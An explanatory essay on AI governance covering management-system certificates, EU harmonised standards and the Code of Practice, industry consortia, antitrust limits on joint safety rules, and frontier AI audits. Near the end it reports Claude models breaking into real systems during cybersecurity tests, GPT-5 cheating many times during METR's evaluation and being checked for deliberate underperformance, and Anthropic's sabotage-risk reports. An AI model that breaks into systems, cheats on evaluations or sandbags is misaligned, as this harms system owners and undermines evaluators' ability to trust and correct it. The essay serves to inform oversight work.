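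Suppose a developer's procedure requires three biologists to rate how much a model helps with weapons-related tasks before release, and a median rating of 3 out of 4 triggers a review by senior management. An auditor would ask for the ratings from recent releases, the biologists' qualifications and the minutes of any review. If one model went out without ratings, the auditor should record a failure to follow the procedure and require a correction. The auditor would not run the test again, and could not conclude that the trigger should have been 2, because the standard does not set a threshold.

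### Who checks the certifiers, and who holds certificates

Certifiers of management systems already had a general rulebook, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO (2025) describes a newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, as adding requirements for those that certify AI management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that this is a new market, which is why the standard has specific criteria for the competence of certifiers' staff. Somebody who has spent ten years auditing password policies may not know what a good test of a language model looks like. (ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for a copy, so an outsider who wants to know exactly what it demands of an auditor has to pay.)

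ISO/IEC 42006 appeared in July 2025, six months after Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate. Anthropic's certifier, Schellman, did have accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board, though. CEPA reports that Britain's national accreditation service approved its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, BSI, only in January 2026.

Some certificates are unaccredited. Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* discloses that the firm isn't yet accredited for this standard and that its certificates will be unaccredited until it is. A customer who sees only "ISO 42001 certified" on a website can't tell whether the certificate is accredited.

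CEPA lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but the certificates cover different things. Microsoft's covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat (Bell, 2025, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*). IBM announced one for the management system behind its Granite language models. OpenAI describes a broader system that covers its consumer and business products and models. The scope matters because a certificate for one product is no evidence about a more powerful model that the company has kept for internal use.

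### What a certificate proves about dangerous capabilities

An accredited certificate is decent evidence that a developer has people responsible for AI risk, a way of assessing it and records that an auditor could follow. It helps support claims about how a company runs itself, and the records make any later, deeper audit easier. A business choosing between two small software suppliers could reasonably prefer the certified one.

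A management-system certificate is very weak evidence that a particular frontier model can't help somebody build a weapon. For example, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its CB-2 threshold for chemical and biological weapons. An audit can confirm that Anthropic had a threshold, ran its tests and followed its procedure for deciding. It can't show that the tests brought out the model's full ability or that the threshold was in the right place, and two developers with thresholds ten times apart could both pass.

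Anthropic's announcement accurately called the certificate "independent validation that we have implemented a comprehensive framework" for identifying and reducing risks. It also listed testing "to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's elements. A casual reader could easily mistake this for a claim that Schellman had verified that Claude behaves as intended. CEPA says more bluntly that the certificate doesn't guarantee that nobody can misuse Claude or that ChatGPT's answers are accurate.

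The certificate also doesn't help much in choosing between frontier developers. Any company with thousands of staff and a competent compliance department can probably get one. If 98% of careful developers and 90% of careless ones would pass, an outsider who starts out 60% confident that a developer is careful should be 62% confident after seeing the certificate. These rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to get, since Roberts and Ziosi found no public dataset even of who has adopted which standards.

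### How EU law gives a standard force

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary. In the European Union, a standard can have legal effect and still be voluntary. Since 1985, many EU product laws have set out only essential requirements and left the technical detail to European standards. The European Commission explained the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks a European standards body to write a standard and reviews the result. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. A company that follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can comply in another way, but it then has to show for itself that it meets those requirements.

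The AI Act uses this system for high-risk AI, such as software for hiring, law enforcement or running critical infrastructure. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI standards, called JTC 21, in 2021. The committee could not simply adopt the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, because the Commission judged it unsuitable for Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. One reason was that the standard and the Act treat risk differently. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Under ISO's definition, an embarrassing lawsuit against the company is a risk in much the same way as an injury to a member of the public.

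JTC 21 instead wrote its own standard, EN 18286, which is also a process standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's whole life. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission had made its first request nearly three and a half years before the standard took effect.

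### The delays at JTC 21

According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the Act.

The standards bodies had already tried to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains an exceptional measure under which a draft can skip the final vote if it gets a positive result in the Enquiry, the stage at which national members and the public comment. Any comments from the Enquiry then wait for the next edition, so the measure saves time by publishing text that the drafters already know people want to change.

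The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, also postponed the rules for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected, so the private committee's slowness contributed to the postponement. The same law requires the Commission to request further standards to help companies comply with the AI Act and existing product laws together.

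The new dates leave companies little time to apply the standards. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish *prEN 18282*, the draft on cybersecurity, in January 2027 and *prEN 18229-1*, on logging, at the end of May 2027. EN 18286 took three months to get from adoption to the Official Journal. If the logging standard takes as long, companies will have about three months to apply it before the rules start.

Some of the delay reflects quality control. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission's checklist calls for reproducible tests and for wording clear enough to "leave no room for arbitrary choices". Those requirements would be difficult for a committee to meet in a hurry, even for hiring software.

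### Private meetings, public law

EU courts treat harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The meetings where people write them are less open. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that large technology companies dominated JTC 21 and that nobody could see whom its experts worked for.

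The Commission's reply supports the second part. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert, but no other affiliation. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants who use information from a meeting must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation unless they have consent or it is in the official minutes.

On dominance, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because an independent consultant may have a technology company as a client, and one of the complainant's demands was that consultants disclose their clients. A headcount also counts someone with five hours a week the same as someone with 80.

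The Commission's better evidence is that groups representing small firms, workers and consumers help to write the standards. Small Business Standards leads the group responsible for quality and risk management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the one on inclusiveness. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. EU grants help to pay for this, with an average of €1.37 million a year going to ANEC and €366,000 to the trade unions for all their standards work.

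In a letter to the European Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She closed the case on 25 November 2026, and the entry under which her office published the Commission's reply records no maladministration. But two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) announced that she wanted the process to be more open. It is hard to see what the public would lose if everyone who helped write a legally effective standard had to name their employer or clients.

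### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

None of these European standards deals with a frontier model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission had not requested standards for them by October 2026. The Commission instead points developers to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the Code with comments from companies, academics and civil society.

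The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer that signs the chapter promises to assess dangers including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and to bring in independent evaluators in many cases. It must also define measurable tiers of risk and explain which it considers acceptable. The chapter goes well beyond ISO/IEC 42001 because it names the dangers and requires tests of the model itself, though the developer still proposes its own limits.

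Other parts are closer to a management standard. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how developers should interpret Commitment 8, which requires them to allocate responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The need for such a report suggests that an auditor checking this commitment today would have to make many judgement calls.

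By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Meta has to comply with the Act whether or not it signs. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while other developers have to find their own way and can expect more questions from the Commission. Only a harmonised standard can give a presumption of conformity, so signing does not bring one. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the Code is therefore a stronger commitment than most voluntary ones, though how strong depends on whether the Commission checks compliance.

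### NIST's framework and CAISI's guidance

The best-known American document is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. It organises the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Its content overlaps a good deal with ISO/IEC 42001, but CEPA notes that the framework has no comparable official certification. A developer can therefore say it follows the framework without a certifier confirming it.

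CAISI, the NIST centre that tests frontier models, also writes guidance that deals more directly with the models. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, drafted guidance on managing the risk that people will misuse powerful models. In January 2026 CAISI published a draft on how to run automated benchmark tests of language models, and in February it began an initiative on standards for AI agents. Agreed methods for running and reporting tests would help outsiders compare developers' results, even before anyone agrees on what result is good enough.

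NIST is also experimenting with "zero drafts". It writes a preliminary text, collects comments from a wide range of people and passes the result to the formal standards bodies. This lets people with a few hours to spare contribute. Some of the civil society participants Roberts and Ziosi interviewed were sceptical, because commenting on a draft is not the same as being present when the committee changes it.

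### Are standards bodies right for this job?

Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees credited the established standards bodies with a strong reputation among governments and industry, orderly procedures and members from many countries. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to base their technical regulations on international standards, so a text from SC 42 can influence law in countries that wouldn't copy an American or Chinese rule. The standards also last, because a developer can't rewrite ISO/IEC 42001 the way it can quickly rewrite its own safety policy.

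Durability is much less of an advantage when the subject changes every few months. A test of dangerous capabilities that a committee designed in 2024 and published in 2026 would probably be useless for the models of 2026. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies should standardise better-established practices rather than the "leading edge", while faster organisations work out the detailed tests. They compare AI with shipping containers, whose manufacturers need only a standard giving dimensions and performance requirements. An AI standard that calls for testing needs a second document to explain how to test. The benchmarks of the industry consortium MLCommons are one candidate.

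Roberts and Ziosi argue against bypassing the formal standards bodies for AI, even though ISO tried to write standards for the internet and lost to a newer and more agile organisation, the Internet Engineering Task Force. They point out that companies had their own reasons to agree on internet protocols. With AI safety, much of the harm falls on other people, so companies need outside pressure, and formal standards can supply some of that pressure through laws and certificates. Their argument seems right, but it also counts against leaving the detailed tests to organisations in which developers have a large say. If the formal standard requires "appropriate testing" and the developers decide what is appropriate, the less accountable body makes the most important decision.

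The objection about values is harder to answer, because standards committees are used to settling disagreements on technical grounds and some disagreements about AI aren't technical. One interviewee gave the example of the American four-fifths rule, under which a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. If half of male applicants get interviews, an interview rate below 40% for women would be a warning sign. The interviewee thought a standard built on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain. An ISO/IEC report on bias avoids the problem by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy and not dealing directly with fairness.

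Dangerous capabilities raise the same difficulty with higher stakes. Biologists can estimate how much a model would help someone make a pathogen, but neither they nor the companies selling the model have any special authority to decide how much extra risk of an epidemic is worth accepting for a better model. The AI Act is supposed to keep such choices in the law and leave only technical details to standards. In practice, it requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "acceptable" without setting a level, and the Code of Practice lets frontier developers propose their own. A standards committee could specify well how to measure the risk, but a legislature or regulator should set the limit, because voters can at least hold it responsible if the limit turns out to be wrong.

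## How industry consortia set shared norms

For now, frontier developers mostly propose their own limits on risk, and each has a reason to propose limits it can meet. They do some of this work together through industry consortia. The two most relevant are the Frontier Model Forum, a group of six large AI companies, and MLCommons, which runs shared benchmarks and has more than 125 member organisations.

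A consortium can settle on common definitions, which one company can't do alone. If one developer reports that its model is below "CB-2" and another that its model is "High" but not "Critical", an outsider can't tell which is more dangerous, because each company wrote its own scale. Members can also warn one another about jailbreaks. Somebody who finds a jailbreak for one chatbot will probably try it on the rest, so a warning from the first company to notice can help the others defend against it.

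Shared tests save scarce experts' time and give outsiders less reason to suspect that a developer made the test easy for its own model. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus research. The biosecurity group SecureBio developed it with a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropists pay for.

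Shared norms also make it easier to see when a company departs from them. If six companies publish results from the same biology test with every release and one of them stops, journalists will probably notice. They are much less likely to notice if each company reports different tests in its own format.

### Reputation as a club good

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), by the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, treats voluntary programmes as clubs. A club good is a benefit that members share and can withhold from everyone else, such as a golf club's course. In a voluntary programme, the benefit is mainly a good reputation, which members earn by following rules that go beyond the law. The value of that reputation depends on how strict the rules are and how well the club enforces them.

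Suppose strict safety rules cost each member of a consortium $20 million a year, and membership is worth $30 million in sales and goodwill. A member that follows the rules gains $10 million, but if nobody checks, a member that ignores them gains the full $30 million. Outsiders eventually learn that membership means little, and its value drops to, say, $15 million. Members that follow the rules now lose money, so they stop following them or leave. Audits, published results and expulsion can prevent this. If the rules are very strict, though, hardly anyone joins.

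Potoski and Prakash tested the theory on more than 3,700 US facilities and ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. Joining improved facilities' compliance with government regulations, even though ISO 14001, like ISO/IEC 42001, sets no performance limits of its own. That is encouraging for process standards. But ISO 14001 requires outside audits, and government inspectors were already checking the facilities. (The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which at first had no outside audits, is the usual cautionary example.)

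### Inside the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. SpaceXAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members. The Forum falls under 501(c)(6), the American tax category for trade associations, though it has a policy against lobbying. Members' fees fund it. Its *Annual Report* for 2024–25 lists revenue of $2 million in the first year and $3 million in the second. The $3 million averages $500,000 per member, which might pay for one or two senior engineers.

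The member companies also govern the Frontier Model Forum. Its board has one employee from each company, and four of the six board members have job titles in policy or global affairs. In its founding announcement, the Forum promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the annual report doesn't mention one.

In club theory's terms, the Frontier Model Forum has moderately strict entry rules and no visible enforcement afterwards. Under its *Membership* criteria as of 2024, a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must also publicly acknowledge the models' risks, publish guidelines for managing them, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. The criteria specify no consequences for a member that stops meeting them.

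The Frontier Model Forum's four workstreams cover biology, cyber capabilities, the security of AI systems, and frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to the end of July 2026. One brief describes an emerging consensus on a core threshold for biological risk. Another sorts information about biology tests into what the public should see, what only trusted experts should see, and what should stay private. An agreed list like this could be useful to outsiders, because a developer that withheld something from the public tier would have to explain why.

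### Sharing threats in private

The Frontier Model Forum's most concrete achievement is a March 2025 agreement among its members to share safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out the terms. Members can share information about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use this information only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, a company that hears about a rival's new cyber capability can use the warning to improve its own tests, but not to plan a competing product.

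In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them improve their models' security. The update gives no numbers or before-and-after comparison. The secrecy is reasonable, since a public collection of working jailbreaks would be dangerous. But it means the exchange could make members more trustworthy without giving outsiders much more reason to believe any particular claim.

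The Forum also argues that taking part in such exchanges shouldn't trigger a duty to report to the government, because companies would then share less. This makes sense for near misses and early warnings, but it would be a bad reason to keep a serious incident from a regulator. The duty to report could depend on what happened, whether or not the company had told other members.

### What the report on third-party assessments commits members to

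Third-party assessment is the practice that should matter most to a sceptical outsider. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three jobs an assessor can do. In confirmation, the assessor reruns the developer's tests or reviews their design and reasoning. In robustness work, the assessor applies its own methods or attacks the safeguards. In supplementation, outside experts help the developer build or run its own tests.

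The distinction is useful because supplementation doesn't check a claim. A developer could truthfully announce that "outside experts worked on our biology evaluation" when consultants had only written some of the questions.

The report describes good methods in detail. For example, it suggests rerunning tests when a model falls just below a dangerous threshold. But the Forum presents all this as current practice "rather than prescribed standards", and developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The Forum suggests that a targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold. However, developers usually judge that distance from their own tests. If those tests underestimate the model's capabilities, the developer will also underestimate how much outside checking the model needs.

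The report also leaves members discretion over the details. Open-ended testing can "also involve internal assessors" who are sufficiently independent of the teams running the main tests. These assessors are still the developer's employees, so this is first-party checking. Outside assessors should get only the minimum information necessary, and the report leaves protocols for sharing their findings to future work. A member could hire no outside assessor, or hire one and keep the results private, without breaking any rule in the report.

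Some of this could easily become a norm that outsiders could check. For instance, members could agree that whenever a result comes within 10% of a threshold, an outside assessor will repeat the test before release and publish whether it got the same result.

### How AILuminate grades a model

MLCommons points out that a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so it needs ongoing testing as well as a design review. AILuminate is the consortium's family of safety and security benchmarks.

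MLCommons released the first full version of its safety benchmark in December 2024, with about 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, suicide, privacy and weapons of mass destruction. Contractors wrote prompts that an ordinary user might type, some openly malicious and some from the perspective of a person at risk. MLCommons published about half for practice and hid the rest, because a developer with the real test could train its model to refuse those exact questions. Several AI models together judged whether each response broke the written rules for its category, and MLCommons kept these models secret too. A company that runs its own model on its own servers still receives the hidden prompts during the test, so they need replacing from time to time.

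Most of the grades compare a system's rate of bad answers with that of a reference based on small, openly available models. The right-hand column below assumes the reference gives bad answers to 2% of prompts.

| Grade | Rule | Rate of bad answers in this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Over 6% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
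| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | Under 1% |
| Excellent | Under 0.1%, whatever the reference rate | Under 0.1% |

To be graded Excellent, a system could give at most 11 bad answers to the 12,000 hidden prompts. MLCommons published the grades by model name, so anyone could compare them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got Very Good, GPT-4o got Good, and no model got Excellent.

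"Good" therefore means roughly as safe as the small models in the reference, which is less safe than most people would guess from the word. The grade also describes how a system responds to ordinary requests, not what it is able to do. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses to do so gets full marks, even though a user with a working jailbreak might still get the instructions. So the grade is decent evidence about everyday safeguards but almost no evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold like CB-2.

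MLCommons compares its work with crash-test ratings for cars. It reports that the share of vehicles with five stars in one large market rose over several decades from almost nothing to more than 86%. This suggests that public grades can change what companies build, although a rating that most vehicles get no longer helps buyers much in choosing between them. To stay useful, an AI benchmark would have to get harder far more quickly than crash tests.

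### Weak rules or a necessary first step?

Critics of consortia can point out that a norm without penalties binds only the companies that would have followed it anyway. In *Industry AI "Standards" May Be a Good Band-Aid*, Gupta (2024) gives the example of model cards, the summaries developers publish about their models. Meta disclosed the training data in the card for its first LLaMA model but not in the one for Llama 2. Nobody could penalise Meta for the omission, because model cards had no required contents.

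Rivals also tend to agree only on what the most reluctant member will accept. The Forum acknowledges that its members often differ in their objectives for third-party assessment and their approach to it. Its report therefore describes the range of members' practices, which every member can endorse without changing its own.

Another worry is that the norms will be too demanding for developers outside the Forum. Its members can afford months of expert testing, but a start-up with 30 staff can't. A rule that developers must monitor users for misuse is easy to follow for a company that runs its model on its own servers, but developers of open-weight models can't follow it when people download the models and run them on their own machines.

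Safety and commercial interest can be hard to separate here. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that efforts to protect critical infrastructure would fail without action on adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its model on a rival's outputs in violation of the terms of service. The danger is real because the copy can have the original's abilities without its safeguards, but the copy is also a cheaper competitor to the Forum's own members.

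Consortia can be defended on the grounds that people have to agree on how to measure something before anyone can enforce a rule about it. A regulator that had required "a biological risk test" in 2023 would have received six tests whose results could not be compared. Gupta, who wants legally enforceable standards, accepts that industry practice is an important source for them and notes that model cards now appear in the EU's AI Act. The Forum's subject is also moving into formal standards. Meserole cites a project at INCITS, a US standards committee for information technology, to write a standard on managing the unique risks of frontier AI.

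This defence works well for test methods and thresholds but badly for disclosure. A company needs no new science to reveal whether it hired an outside assessor, what the assessor saw and whether the company could block publication, so the Forum's members could agree this month to disclose all three.

### When antitrust law allows joint safety rules

Rivals who agree on rules must also consider antitrust law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, regardless of any justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

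The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp argued in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (September 2026) that AI safety needs rules before products are released, and that legislation alone would be too political and too slow. He thinks a naked agreement to restrain innovation, meaning one with no purpose beyond the restraint, is unlikely to work. Courts have generally not supported such agreements, though he allows that a sufficiently powerful threat might change that. He also argues that competitors who maximise profits would choose the most profitable pace of innovation, which would almost certainly be much slower than the best one.

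Hovenkamp prefers a properly constructed standards organisation, perhaps with government participation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one without government oversight, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. About 600 private standards organisations operate in the United States, and courts usually judge genuine standard-setting under the rule of reason. In *Eliason*, a case about commercial refrigerators, the court required a challenger to show either discrimination against its products or manifestly anticompetitive conduct. He adds that members of a standards organisation may agree not to deploy a product that the organisation has identified as unsafe.

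Distrust of profit-maximising companies still applies when they sit on a standards committee, but a standard has written criteria that a court can compare with the evidence. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel electrical conduit organised a vote to keep plastic conduit out of a building code, regardless of its merits. In *Hydrolevel*, competitors used false statements to get a standards body to disapprove a rival's valve. Both cases led to antitrust liability. Frontier developers could face the same liability if they voted for a monitoring rule mainly because open-weight competitors couldn't meet it.

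Companies can also use a standard to boycott another firm. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas association had refused its heater a seal of approval and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court let the claim go ahead. Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to the Forum and rent out computing power. If they agreed not to host any model without a Forum certificate, a small developer could make a very similar claim.

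A joint pause carries the most legal risk. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) considers a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is little antitrust risk because the companies have no agreement. If they sign a formal pact, a court could treat it as a limit on output and therefore illegal per se. If each company contracts separately with the same auditor, the risk is somewhere in between. Notification, verification and penalties make a pause believable, but they also prove that the companies had an agreement.

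Safety may not be an accepted defense either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". LawAI's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* finds more room for professional standards that correct a market failure, such as clients knowing less than professionals, provided the standards don't directly affect price or output. A common rule for reporting test results would fit that description well, but an agreement not to release new models before June would not.

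The hard cases are in between. Suppose members agree not to sell any model that scores above a certain level on a virology test unless it has specified safeguards. Hovenkamp's account suggests that this is an ordinary product safety rule. But if no available safeguard is good enough, the rule works as a pause, and Felstead's concerns apply.

### The argument over an exemption

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, arguing that the exchange was an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). To win, they will have to show that the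 four executives made an agreement rather than just expressed similar opinions in public.

Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption to start work. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to add one to the annual defence bill, but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), critics on the other side of politics, called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

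Most of the antitrust experts in an informal poll for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption too, but many wanted guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. The two agencies issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, but the Biden administration withdrew them. In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), ITIF criticized the loss of the guidelines' "safety zones," which companies could use to identify projects that were very unlikely to cause antitrust problems. The agencies are now considering new guidelines, and the American Antitrust Institute has urged them to leave safety zones out.

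Legal uncertainty may already be discouraging useful work. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, although testing before release would have been more valuable. An analysis in Lawfare suggested that fear of regulators might be one reason for this limit. But the lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate implies. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for example, joint research ventures that notify the government get rule-of-reason treatment and face ordinary damages instead of triple damages. Standards organisations can get similar protection, but it doesn't cover the companies that take part in them.

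New guidelines would probably be enough to encourage common tests and information sharing. They would do less for a joint pause, because they wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like the four subscribers. Felstead points out that a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would largely solve that problem, since companies that obey a legal requirement aren't conspiring. He sees no sign that Congress is about to pass one.

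## How auditors check a developer's claims

A law requiring developers to stop at a specified threshold would only work if somebody could check whether a model had reached it. A company's own commitments and a consortium's rules need checking too. Brundage and colleagues call this work frontier AI auditing, which they define as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information.

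If a company's procedure requires ratings from biologists, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would only check that the ratings exist. A frontier AI auditor would also ask whether the biologists' test was sound, and might run it again.

### Scope and access

The auditor and the developer first agree on what the audit will cover. Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. An audit need not cover all four, but they warn against drawing conclusions about the whole company from tests of a model in isolation.

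Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains an example of a problem that testing the public product can miss. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters didn't run on contractor chats for about eleven months, until April 2026. Someone testing the public product during those months could have found the filters working perfectly.

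The two sides also have to agree on access. Depending on the audit's scope, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see the model's internals, how the company trained it and allocates computing power, and records of who decided what. They also want auditors to interview staff. To protect secrets, a company could show some material to only a few auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that is too sensitive to share, although the auditors would need a reason to trust the summary.

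METR's access to Anthropic has grown quickly. In a 2025 pilot review, METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation (METR, 2025). In early 2026 it tested internal models at four developers, Anthropic among them, and read the models' chains of thought (the text a model produces while working towards an answer), according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. In October Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace.

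Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the reasoning behind this. The company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. It wants evaluators who understand how tests go wrong and who hold no equity in the company. (It had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.)

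Preparing evidence for an auditor can reveal problems before the auditor reads it. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff assembling files for METR in August found transcripts that this search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

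Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other cases as serious. This is fairly reassuring, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, and the earlier search had probably seemed thorough too.

### Testing, findings and the developer's reply

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria for the tests, because a developer that picks the test can pick one its model will pass. Auditors also need to know whether the test conditions were fair. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist". METR said in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that the results were not misleading. METR also had an AI read GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. METR concluded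 that this was unlikely, but it also caught the model cheating many times.

The auditor then writes up its findings, and the developer responds. Developers should be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. This gets complicated when the auditor is reviewing a document, because the developer can rewrite it in response to the criticism.

METR deals with this by reviewing both the original and the corrected version of a report. In March 2026 it reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed a 3 March version and documented how its two reviews differed (METR, 2026). It did the same in May for part of another Anthropic report, and recommended that readers use the review of the original. That is good advice, because someone who sees only the corrected version can't learn how many mistakes the company made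 before an outsider looked, which is useful for judging its next report.

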